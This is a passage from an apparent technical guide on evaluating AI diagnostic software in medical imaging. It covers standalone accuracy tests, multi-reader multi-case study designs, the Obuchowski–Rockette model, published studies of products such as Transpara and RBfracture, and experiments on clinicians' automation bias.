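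Large samples also show where the software is weaker. Vara's AUC was 0.927 on images from Siemens machines and 0.895 on images from GE machines. The best threshold can also differ between machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, giving each of three devices its own threshold reduced the number of examinations the software flagged by nearly a third, but the software would still have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' consensus meeting as the screening programme normally did.

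Anyone with access to the software and suitable cases can run a standalone test, so the evidence need not come from the manufacturer. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools independent tests of commercial products, including four studies each of C-Spine and HealthVCF. C-Spine had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97%, while HealthVCF had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87%. Because the studies used different patients, these figures are only a rough guide to each product's performance and can't be used to rank the products.

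The test is also easy to repeat after a software change. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. However, 11 screen-detected cancers scored 10 with version 1.7 but lower with version 2.1.

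The update may also have a drawback. Radiologists had recalled 3,071 women in this sample who turned out not to have cancer. The old version gave 25.2% of these women's examinations a score of 10, and the new version 31.4%. Radiologists who see a 10 might be more inclined to recall such women, or might learn to discount the score. Larsen and colleagues therefore describe the net benefit in practice as unknown. They also note that several mammography products now reach a similar AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 on Norwegian data. They suggest that standalone accuracy may be near its limit, and that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine the software with radiologists.

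### Comparing the software with clinicians

*Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019), the best-known standalone test of a mammography product, compared an earlier version of Transpara with 101 radiologists. According to a summary from Radboudumc (2019), the Dutch university hospital behind the study, the software's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the software would have met any non-inferiority margin larger than 0.003. Its AUC was higher than that of 61.4% of the radiologists.

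This was strong evidence that the algorithm could rank mammograms about as well as an average breast radiologist. But the radiologists in the comparison were not using it. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues explain that a test of software against clinicians addresses whether the software could replace part of their work. The study's researchers called for further study of the software in screening. In a separate reader study, radiologists' AUC rose by 0.02 with the software's support, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in mammography*.

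Software and clinicians can be equally accurate but find different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, covered 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers. The researchers set the software's threshold so that its specificity matched that of the radiologists who read each mammogram first. The software found 1,273 cancers and the radiologists found 1,291. The software found 117 of the interval cancers, compared with the radiologists' 39, but the radiologists found 96 more of the screen-detected cancers. A radiologist who still found every cancer they would have found alone and accepted all the software's correct flags would find more cancers than either. The study could not show how close real radiologists would come to this.

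Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in their study, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*. Their software marks cancer on microscope images of prostate biopsies and suggests a grade from 1 to 5, which helps doctors decide on treatment. They ran it on 150 slides, and 11 pathologists read the same slides without it. Two specialists in urological pathology set the reference standard.

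The software recognised all 109 slides with cancer, while the majority verdict of the 11 pathologists missed two. With only 109 cancer slides, the software's true sensitivity could still be about 97%. Of the 41 benign slides, the software correctly classified 38 and the pathologists 39. The researchers had set a target of false positives in no more than 5% of all cases, and they report narrowly missing it at 7.3%. That figure is the software's three false positives as a share of the 41 benign slides. As a share of all 150 slides, it is 2%, which would have met the target. A false-positive target therefore needs a clear denominator as well as a clear threshold.

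Grading was less accurate. The software gave the same grade as the specialists on 57 of the 109 cancers, a higher grade on 47 and a lower one on five. A pathologist who noticed that folded tissue or inflammation had caused an error would correct the grade without harm to the patient, but one who trusted the coloured overlay might report a more dangerous cancer than the patient has. Saraf and colleagues say that their study had no AI-assisted reader arm, so it could not show whether the software makes pathologists more accurate, faster or more consistent. They recommend comparing unaided pathologists, the software alone and assisted pathologists on the same cases, and recording how many of the changes pathologists make after seeing the output are correct.

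### Why standalone accuracy does not fix assisted accuracy

A short calculation shows how much the missing arm can matter. Take a patient who has the disease. The software either flags it, with a probability equal to its sensitivity $Se$, or misses it. If the software flags the disease, the reader accepts the flag with probability $a$. If the software misses it, the reader finds it anyway with probability $b$. The sensitivity of the two together is

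$$\text{Team sensitivity} = Se \times a + (1 - Se) \times b$$

A standalone test measures $Se$ and gives no information about $a$ or $b$. The example below uses invented values and assumes that an unaided reader has a sensitivity of 0.85.

| Software's sensitivity ($Se$) | Correct flags accepted ($a$) | Missed disease found by reader ($b$) | Team sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.915 |
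| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.905 |

With the same software, whose own sensitivity is 0.90, the team's sensitivity ranges from 0.825 to 0.915. The low figure is worse than the reader's 0.85 without software, even though the software is more sensitive than the reader. A drop like this could easily happen. Suppose the reader alone would find 85% of cancers, whether or not the software flags them. With the software, the reader still accepts 85% of the correct flags, so the flags add nothing. But the reader now looks less carefully where there is no flag and finds only 60% of the cancers there.

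A better algorithm does not guarantee a better team. Raising the software's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.94 would raise the team's from 0.915 to 0.929 if the reader behaved as before. If the reader came to rely on the improved software and found only 20% of the cancers it missed ($b = 0.20$), the team's sensitivity would fall to 0.905. Experiments on automation bias have measured this kind of over-reliance. A low $b$ may also have a less worrying cause, since the cancers an excellent algorithm misses may be very hard for anyone to see.

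The threshold can also affect $a$. Lowering NoduleMark's threshold from 60 to 40 would raise its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.96 but add 995 false alarms per 10,000 people. Radiologists who have to dismiss so many false circles might start dismissing correct ones. If $a$ fell from 0.95 to 0.88 and $b$ stayed at 0.60, the team's sensitivity would fall from 0.915 to about 0.869.

Hovda and colleagues' data show that a correct warning is not enough by itself to ensure a diagnosis. The 1% of examinations that Vara scored as most suspicious included 147 interval cancers. One or both radiologists had already sent 51 of these to a consensus meeting, but the women left screening without a diagnosis. The data do not show how often correct warnings fail, because interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening missed.

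The formula for false positives has the same form. If $Sp$ is the software's specificity, $c$ is the chance that the reader accepts a false flag, and $d$ is the chance that the reader raises a false alarm where the software raised none, then

$$\text{Team false-positive rate} = (1 - Sp) \times c + Sp \times d$$

NoduleMark wrongly circles something on the scans of 1,990 of the 9,950 people without cancer. If radiologists accept 40% of those false flags and raise false alarms for 2.5% of the remaining 7,960 people, they recommend follow-up for 995 people (796 plus 199), a false-positive rate of 10%. The rate would be 14% if they accepted 60% of the false flags, and 4% if they accepted 10%.

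The reader and software together get the same results as the software alone only in special cases, such as when the reader accepts every flag, right or wrong, and adds none of their own ($a = c = 1$ and $b = d = 0$).

### When the user also supplies the input

For some products, $Se$ also depends on the user, who creates the image that the software analyses, so it is not the fixed property of the software assumed so far. In an ultrasound examination, the operator moves the probe, freezes a picture and may also outline the area of interest.

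Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) tested diagnostic accuracy in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* with 20 operators, from final-year medical students to senior registrars in ear, nose and throat surgery. Each operator scanned the same five patients, who each had a thyroid nodule. One of the nodules was cancer. Each patient stayed at one station with one ultrasound machine, and the operators changed stations every ten minutes. At each station, they assessed the nodule, chose an image for a program called S-Detect, noted whether it classed the nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant, and then assessed the nodule again.

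S-Detect's accuracy averaged 71.3% but ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The patients, machines and software were the same for everyone, so the choice of image probably explains the variation. The cancer was the hardest case, recognised in only 15% of the scans. S-Detect was not significantly more accurate for experienced operators.

The program also did not improve the operators' decisions about which nodules to biopsy. Their decisions were correct in 69.8% of cases before they saw its output and in 69.3% afterwards. They changed 11 recommendations, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

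The experiment had only five patients, so one different answer moves an operator's score by 20 percentage points, and a single cancer is little evidence of sensitivity in general. The wide range is therefore better evidence that the operator affects the result than of how large the effect is. Another study of thyroid software, *Computer‐Aided Diagnosis in the Evaluation of Thyroid Nodules*, found moderate to strong agreement between operators on most features of a nodule but weak agreement on its shape. The researchers concluded that performance still depends partly on the operator.

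A test on stored images can hide this problem. Edström and colleagues note that in earlier studies of S-Detect, very experienced operators had usually taken the scans and selected the best image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) also distinguishes experiments on existing images from live scanning. It describes a test on 100 slides of thyroid cells in which an algorithm's AUC was 0.978 with slide-scanner images and 0.895 with smartphone photographs of the same slides. The problem affects NoduleMark less, because a CT scanner follows a set protocol and the radiologist doesn't choose which part of the scan the software sees. For ultrasound software, a standalone result is incomplete without a description of who took the images and how.

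### The case for leaving readers out

Supporters of algorithm-only tests can point to weaknesses in reader studies. These studies are expensive because each clinician has to read every case, often twice, so they tend to be small. Their results also depend on the readers chosen. Ten radiologists from a teaching hospital may use NoduleMark differently from those in a small clinic, and either group may change its habits after a year. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of reader studies in cancer imaging in which half the studies raised concerns about bias and many used enriched sets of cases. A manufacturer might reasonably prefer a precise figure for the algorithm, which is the part of the system it controls.

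The objection about cost is a good reason not to demand a large reader study for every question. The objection about the choice of readers is weaker. If results vary between readers, they will probably vary between hospitals too, and removing the readers from the test only hides that variation. Testing the algorithm on more cases doesn't reveal it either. With a million examinations, Hovda and colleagues could place Vara's AUC between 0.917 and 0.924. But in the worked example, the team's sensitivity varied by nine percentage points even though the software's was known exactly. For software that advises a clinician, a rough estimate of the team's accuracy is more relevant than a precise estimate of the algorithm's.

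The defence is most convincing for updates. A manufacturer that has already tested readers with one version could run the next version on the same stored cases and see which results change. Between the two versions of Transpara, 69 of the 737 screen-detected cancers moved into or out of the top score. If the interface stayed the same, a new reader study could focus on cases like these and on healthy cases whose scores had changed. The manufacturer would still have to assume that readers treat the remaining cases as they did before.

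A manufacturer can also use a standalone result to help plan the first reader study. Suppose again that the software's sensitivity is 0.90, that unaided readers reach 0.85 and that readers find 60% of what the software misses. Solving the formula for $a$ shows that readers must accept at least 88% of the correct flags for the software not to lower their sensitivity. If they find only 20% of what it misses, they must accept at least 92%. The manufacturer can calculate these limits from stored cases and a few assumptions, but needs a reader study to find out whether readers meet them.

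## Reader studies with and without the software

In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret the same cases with and without the software, and the researchers check both sets of answers against a reference standard. For NoduleMark, ten radiologists might each read 200 stored CT scans twice, once with the circles and once without, and their decisions would not affect any patient. The results would show how often they accept correct circles, how often they find cancers that the software misses, and whether they do better with the software than without it.

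The FDA has required this design for evaluating imaging products before they go on sale in the US, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. The MDR does not require it.

### Dividing the cases among the readers

In a fully crossed design, every reader interprets every case both with and without the software. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes this as the most frequently used design and the most efficient for a given number of readers and cases. Each reader is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between readers have little effect on the result. The drawback is the workload, since ten radiologists reading 200 scans twice must complete 4,000 readings.

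In one type of split-plot design, one group of readers uses the software and another group doesn't. No one has to read a case twice, but chance differences between the groups make the comparison less precise. Hillis and Schartz worked out an example from a study of two MRI techniques. A fully crossed study needed 8 readers, 134 cases and 2,144 readings. A study with separate groups needed 20 readers, 135 cases and 2,700 readings for the same statistical power.

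In another version, each reader has their own cases and reads them under both conditions. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* used this design for prostate MRI, dividing 480 cases among 16 readers. Each reader read 30 cases twice, for a total of 960 readings, whereas a fully crossed study of the same cases would have required 15,360. But the manufacturer needs many more cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and a reader with a poor score may have had harder cases. A mixed design is a compromise in which several groups of readers each read their own set of cases.

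### The order of reading

Readers who remember a scan from the first reading have an advantage in the second. Researchers therefore often separate the two readings by a washout period, usually of at least a month, and show the cases in random order. They can also counterbalance the sessions so that practice helps both conditions about equally. In *Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography* (2020), 14 radiologists read half of 240 mammograms with the software and half without it in the first session, and swapped the halves after a washout period.

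Without counterbalancing, the effect of the software is hard to separate from the effect of practice. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists read all the X-rays without the software in the first round and with it in the second. Any improvement in the second round could come partly from knowing the images or the viewing platform better.

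In a sequential reading, the reader records an unaided answer, immediately sees the software's output and then gives a final answer. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used this method with six intensive care doctors who looked for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung. Sequential reading needs no washout period and shows which answers changed. However, the reader also gets a second look, which might have revealed the problem even without the software. The method suits products intended for second reading. NoduleMark's manufacturer intends it for concurrent reading, so a sequential study would test a different use.

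### Choosing the cases and the readers

Reader studies usually need enriched sets, because including 100 lung cancers at a prevalence of 0.5% would mean reading about 20,000 scans twice. Researchers may also select difficult cases, which leave more room for improvement. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* drew most of its stroke cases from the quarter that the researchers classed as challenging. Its five readers' average AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 with the software, but the gain in an ordinary series of stroke patients would probably be smaller.

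Anyone interpreting a reader study needs to know how its cases were selected, but published reports often leave this out. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, an older review of how researchers report these studies, found that two-thirds selected cases by criteria beyond the disease itself, and only about half of those explained how.

The readers should resemble the users in the intended purpose. A manufacturer that sells to specialists could get a flattering result by recruiting beginners, who usually have more to gain. Studies in the older review had a median of six readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four, and preferably more, if the conclusion is meant to apply to readers outside the study.

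With fewer readers, they suggest an analysis that treats the readers as fixed, so the conclusion covers only the people in the study. This analysis needs fewer cases. In their MRI example, a study with five readers needed 213 cases for a conclusion about readers and patients in general, but only 126 for a conclusion about those five readers. A notified body should check which analysis the manufacturer used, because radiologists who were not in the study will use NoduleMark.

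### What to measure

Studies measure AUC by having readers rate how suspicious each case looks, for example from 1 to 100. They measure sensitivity and specificity from the decisions readers would make in practice, such as whether to recall the patient. The two methods can give different results. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers gave both a rating and a decision for every case. Their AUC improved modestly with the software, but their accuracy did not change significantly. If a rating of 70 is already enough for a recall, a radiologist who raises a cancer's rating from 70 to 80 may improve the AUC without changing the patient's care. To support a claim that radiologists miss fewer cancers, a study therefore has to report sensitivity at their usual threshold, along with specificity to show any increase in false alarms.

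Researchers should also record where the reader marked a suspected cancer, since a mark in the wrong place could otherwise count as a detection. Reading time is another endpoint, because a product that improves accuracy slightly but doubles the time per scan may be of little use to a hospital.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Ten radiologists who read the same 200 scans produce 2,000 readings per condition, but these are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the set happens to contain several easy cancers, all ten will look good. The usual method for dealing with this is the Obuchowski–Rockette model, which Hillis and Schartz set out as

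$$\hat{\theta}_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_{ij}$ is the AUC that reader $j$ achieves in condition $i$, without or with the software. The overall level is $\mu$, and $\tau_i$ is the average effect of the condition, so the difference between the two values of $\tau$ is the gain the manufacturer wants to know. The term $R_j$ is how much better or worse reader $j$ is than the average reader, and $(\tau R)_{ij}$ accounts for the software helping some readers more than others. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is error from the particular cases chosen and from a reader's inconsistency.

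The errors are related because the readers share cases. The model represents this with three covariances, which measure how much two errors tend to rise and fall together. The values below are invented for a NoduleMark study.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2_{TR}$ | Variation in how much the software helps different readers | 0.0002 |
| $\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$ | Variance of the error in one reader's AUC | 0.0012 |
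| $\text{Cov}_1$ | Shared error for the same reader with and without the software | 0.0006 |
| $\text{Cov}_2$ | Shared error for different readers in the same condition | 0.0005 |
| $\text{Cov}_3$ | Shared error for different readers in different conditions | 0.0004 |

For $J$ readers in a fully crossed study, the variance of the difference in mean AUC is

$$\frac{2}{J}\left[\sigma^2_{TR} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon} - \text{Cov}_1 + (J-1)(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3)\right]$$

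$R_j$ drops out because each reader takes part in both conditions. $\text{Cov}_1$ has a minus sign because luck that helps a reader equally with and without the software cancels out of the difference. The final part is for luck that all the readers share in one condition but not the other. For example, the set may contain cancers that the software happens to mark unusually well. Adding readers doesn't average this out, because they all see the same marks.

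With ten readers, the variance is 0.2 × (0.0002 + 0.0012 − 0.0006 + 9 × 0.0001), or 0.00034. Its square root is the standard error, about 0.018. The table shows how certain a measured gain of 0.03 would be with ten readers, with twenty readers, and with twice as many cases. Doubling the cases halves every term except $\sigma^2_{TR}$.

| Study | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for a gain of 0.03 |
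|---|---|---|
| 10 readers | 0.018 | −0.007 to 0.067 |
| 20 readers, same cases | 0.016 | −0.002 to 0.062 |
| 10 readers, twice the cases | 0.014 | 0.002 to 0.058 |

Doubling the number of cases would let the study rule out, at the usual significance level, that the software has no effect. Doubling the readers instead would take the same number of extra readings, but it would reduce the standard error much less and would not be enough. With these cases, the standard error cannot fall below 0.014, however many readers take part.

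A measured gain of 0.03 may also differ from the true gain. If the true gain were 0.03, the original study would have only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant result. With ten readers, it would need more than four times as many cases to reach the usual target of 80%. A manufacturer that runs a small study and finds no significant gain has therefore learned little about whether the software works. For this reason, Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the confidence interval, not just whether the result was significant.

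If readers varied more, making $\sigma^2_{TR}$ large, adding cases would barely help and the study would need more readers. The manufacturer should estimate these values from a pilot study or a similar earlier study.

### The Transpara reader study of 2019

The best-known early reader study of a modern mammography product appeared in *Radiology* in 2019. Fourteen US radiologists read 240 examinations twice, once with Transpara 1.3 and once without, at least four weeks apart. The set contained 100 examinations with cancer, 40 that had led to false alarms in screening and 100 normal ones. Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, paid for the study.

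The average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 (confidence interval for the gain: 0.01 to 0.03). Sensitivity rose from 83% to 86%. Specificity rose from 77% to 79%, which could have been chance. The AUC gain was smaller than the 0.03 in the NoduleMark example, but it was clear because the standard error was well under 0.01. Most readers' results changed little with the software, so much of the chance variation from the choice of cases cancelled out in the comparison.

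Twelve of the 14 radiologists had a higher AUC with the software, and the other two had no change. The less experienced half gained 0.03 on average and the more experienced half 0.01. The researchers did not correct these subgroup results for multiple comparisons, so they only suggest that less experienced radiologists benefit more.

The study also checked whether radiologists had located the cancers correctly. If a radiologist had not marked a cancer within 1.5 cm of its centre, the researchers replaced the rating with the lowest one that radiologist had used. The averages then fell to 0.84 without the software and 0.87 with it, so the gain was not due to correct ratings based on the wrong part of the breast.

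Reading time hardly changed, at 146 seconds per examination without the software and 149 with it. But with the software, the radiologists were 11% faster on examinations with a low Transpara score and 2% slower on those with a high score. Low scores are far more common in real screening than in an enriched set, so the researchers expected the software to cut reading time in real screening by about 4.5%. Only a study in routine screening could confirm this laboratory projection.

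### Recent studies of CE-marked products

AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) describes a 2026 study of RBfracture, a CE-marked product that looks for fractures on X-rays of the arms and legs. The study avoided several of the usual weaknesses of reader studies. It included 1,500 consecutive patients with suspected fractures, 500 each from hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, without enriching the set. Twelve clinicians, four from each hospital, each read their own hospital's 500 cases with and without the software. They included senior and junior radiologists and emergency doctors.

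The clinicians' sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points with the software, while their specificity changed by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. The software alone had a sensitivity of 80% to 86%, depending on the hospital. For hands and wrists, it was 75% at one hospital and over 90% at the other two. The study is good evidence that the product helps clinicians like these find fractures, but the researchers still called for prospective studies of workflow and patient outcomes.

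An average across such different readers can hide how much the software helps each group. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that sensitivity rose from 73% to 87% with software, with almost no change in specificity. Among junior clinicians, sensitivity rose by 21 points. A manufacturer that wants to sell to both juniors and specialists should therefore report results for each group separately.

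Breast ultrasound shows a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* describes a 2025 study in which Irmici and colleagues evaluated Koios DS Breast, another CE-marked product, on 226 lesions in 222 patients at one centre. Radiologists at every level of experience did better with the software, and the junior breast radiologist gained most.

A larger number of readers doesn't guarantee better evidence. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested hChestXR, MDR-certified chest X-ray software, in an online survey of 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Each doctor looked at 20 X-rays, half showing a pneumothorax, and answered one question before seeing the software's output and another afterwards. For subtle cases, the share that doctors "captured" rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. The increase was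 statistically significant for general practitioners, trainees and specialists alike.

The researchers' counting method inflates this result. They counted a case as captured if the doctor either suspected a pneumothorax at first or ordered a CT scan after seeing the software's output. A case was still counted if the doctor recognised a pneumothorax and then changed their mind, so the figure could not fall after doctors saw the output. They also used only X-rays on which the software was right. The survey is evidence that doctors respond to correct alerts, since 62% of the "no" answers in subtle cases turned into CT orders, but it is weak evidence of how accurate doctors would be when using the product.

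The meta-analysis of cancer reader studies cited by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues estimated that sensitivity rose by an average of 12 percentage points, from 67% to 79%, and specificity by 5 points. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because of concerns about bias in half the studies.

### What the laboratory changes

Radiologists in a reader study have no phone calls or waiting patients, and they often have less information than usual, such as no earlier images. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, asked 22 readers to settle cases in which Google's mammography software or a radiologist had recommended a recall. When earlier mammograms were available, readers said these changed their decision in 60% of cases. A study without earlier mammograms would therefore withhold information that readers rely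 on.

Radiologists behave differently in a laboratory study than in the clinic, and researchers call this difference the laboratory effect. In 2008, Gur and colleagues compared the same radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in both settings. The radiologists did better in the clinic, and their results there varied less.

Readers work in the laboratory both with and without the software, so the effect of the laboratory setting should largely cancel out of the difference if the software helps equally in the laboratory and the clinic. It does not cancel out if a tired radiologist at the end of a shift relies on the software more than a volunteer who knows that researchers are watching.

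Enrichment also changes how much a reader should trust the software. In a set with 100 cancers and 140 other scans, about 76% of the people with a NoduleMark circle would have cancer, compared with about 2% in ordinary screening. Radiologists who notice this have good reason to accept circles they would dismiss at work. They may also lower their own threshold for calling a scan positive.

Enriching the sample is often the only practical option for a rare disease, and an AUC is less sensitive than a recall rate to a shift in the readers' threshold. Fractures are common, so the RBfracture researchers could avoid enrichment. Warren and colleagues avoided it for breast cancer by starting from 50,000 women, using the first radiologist's original decisions, and asking their readers to judge only the 8,732 cases that needed a further decision. The mix of cases was therefore realistic, but the study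 tested how readers settle such cases, not how they first read a mammogram with the software.

Errors in a reader study harm nobody, which can make readers more willing to risk a false positive or a false negative. In the Transpara study, one of the 14 radiologists recalled a healthy 62-year-old woman when reading unaided, and five did so with the software. In practice, each recall would have meant further tests for her, and the radiologists might have hesitated longer. The absence of harm is also a good reason to use reader studies, because researchers can safely test how clinicians react when the software is wrong, including by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

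Some readers can also get worse even when the average improves. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, all 13 readers gained sensitivity, by 18 to 66 points, but only ten gained specificity. The Obuchowski–Rockette model can help estimate how many readers get worse. In the NoduleMark example, $\sigma^2_{TR}$ is 0.0002, so the true gain varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the average gain is 0.03, about 7% of radiologists would do worse with the software.

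Publishing each reader's result would help, but individual results are imprecise. With the same invented values, a radiologist whose true gain is 0.03 would appear to get worse in about one study in five. Individual results are best used to show how widely readers vary, and a reader who appears to do worse needs to be tested on more cases before anyone draws a conclusion about that person.

Finally, the readers may not resemble European users. All 14 radiologists in the Transpara study worked in the US, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while many European programmes use two. Treating the readers as a random sample in the statistical analysis cannot fix this, because it extends the result only to similar readers. The AUC may still carry over to Europe, since finding a tumour on an image is arguably the same task everywhere, but sensitivity and specificity are less likely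 to, because recall rates differ a good deal between countries. The RBfracture study shows that recruiting users from several European hospitals is feasible.

### Better than unaided readers, or better than the software

A reader study can show that clinicians improve with the software without showing that they do better than the software alone. In several studies, only the first was true. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, includes a 2022 Korean study of the mammography product Lunit INSIGHT MMG with five breast specialists and five general radiologists. The table lists the Korean study's results alongside those of the stroke study and of *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, in which three radiologists looked for a type of bowel obstruction on children's X-rays.

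| Task and measure | Readers alone | Readers with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, specialists (AUC) | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| Mammography, general radiologists (AUC) | 0.684 | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Stroke, sensitivity | 74.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| Stroke, specificity | 88.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Bowel obstruction, sensitivity | 49.7% | 47.6% | 81.7% |
| Bowel obstruction, specificity | 77.1% | 93.0% | 81.7% |

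In the mammography study, both groups improved a great deal with the software but still performed worse than the software alone. In the stroke study, readers with the software found slightly fewer strokes than the software alone but raised far fewer false alarms, so neither was better on both measures. *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026) reported a similar trade-off. The software alone had a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of 73%. With the software, seven of the eight junior doctors found more fractures, and their average specificity stayed at about 90%.

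The bowel obstruction study is more worrying because radiologists using the software found no more of the sick children than they did without it, even though the software recognised most of them. They did become better at ruling the condition out, but one radiologist, whose specificity had been only 55%, accounted for about four-fifths of the average gain in specificity. With only three readers, the study is weak evidence about radiologists in general.

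*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, which include most diagnosis. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A likely reason is that people who are less accurate than the AI have trouble telling which of its answers to reject.

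This average may not hold for a particular product, because the experiments differed widely in tasks and users. The later results for stroke and hip fractures also show that the conclusion can depend on how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed case.

Some of the apparent loss may come from counting a recall as correct even when the software did not mark the cancer correctly. Warren and colleagues found 93 women with cancer whom the software had correctly recalled but the readers had not. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the software had not marked the cancer correctly, so the readers had rejected a wrong mark. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the readers still overruled it.

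If radiologists' AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with NoduleMark while the software alone reached 0.89, the manufacturer would have good evidence that the software serves its intended purpose of helping radiologists. But the manufacturer could not claim that a radiologist using NoduleMark is more accurate than NoduleMark alone, and it would have reason to find out which correct circles the radiologists were dismissing.

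## Experiments on automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Experiments on this bias examine separately what clinicians do when the software is wrong, whereas a reader study usually averages clinicians' results over all its cases, and the software is right in most of them.

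Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong output. For example, a radiologist might recommend follow-up for a normal blood vessel because NoduleMark circled it. In an omission error, the clinician misses something, such as a cancer, because the software did not flag it. In the formulas for team accuracy, commission errors raise $c$, the chance that the reader accepts a false flag, and omission errors lower $b$, the chance that the reader finds disease the software missed.

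### Bias, reasonable trust and ignored advice

A doctor can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a doctor can't tell whether a faint line on an X-ray is a fracture and knows that the software is right in nine out of ten such cases. Following the software makes sense, even though the doctor will be wrong one time in ten. It would be bias if the doctor could have seen that the bone was intact but stopped looking once the software had flagged a fracture.

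Researchers can't directly observe whether an image holds enough information for a clinician to get it right, so they often use the clinician's own unaided answer as a guide. If the clinician was right without the software and wrong with it, the image probably held enough. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with software after a two-week break. Wrong software estimates overturned correct human ones at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review of other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

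For numerical estimates, researchers can also calculate how far the software pulls a person's answer towards its own:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{software's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees a software estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the software and 1 means copying it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the software's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. They treat this as anchoring, or giving too much weight to information seen early on, but note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is good and independent of one's own estimate. The 7% of reversals is therefore better evidence of bias than the software's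 average influence on the final answer.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model the wrong questions, but the trial did not test the reason. Ignored advice also matters for safety, because making clinicians distrust the software would reduce automation bias but lead them to ignore more good advice.

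### How experiments isolate the bias

In one method, researchers write wrong suggestions, present them to clinicians as software output, and compare the clinicians' answers on those cases with their answers on other cases. The researchers can choose the number and severity of the errors, but the errors may not resemble those of a real product.

The other method is to collect cases that a real product got wrong and have clinicians read them with and without its output. These errors are realistic, but an accurate product makes few of them. If a reader study of NoduleMark included 100 cancers, the software would miss only about ten. To learn much about omission errors, the manufacturer would have to add more cancers that the software missed and report those cases separately.

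Researchers can count how often clinicians' answers change from wrong to correct, and from correct to wrong, when they use AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for a research model that helps diagnose lung tissue. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without the model, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of answers.

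| | Correct with software | Wrong with software |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without software | 4,327 | 32 |
| Wrong without software | 477 | 428 |

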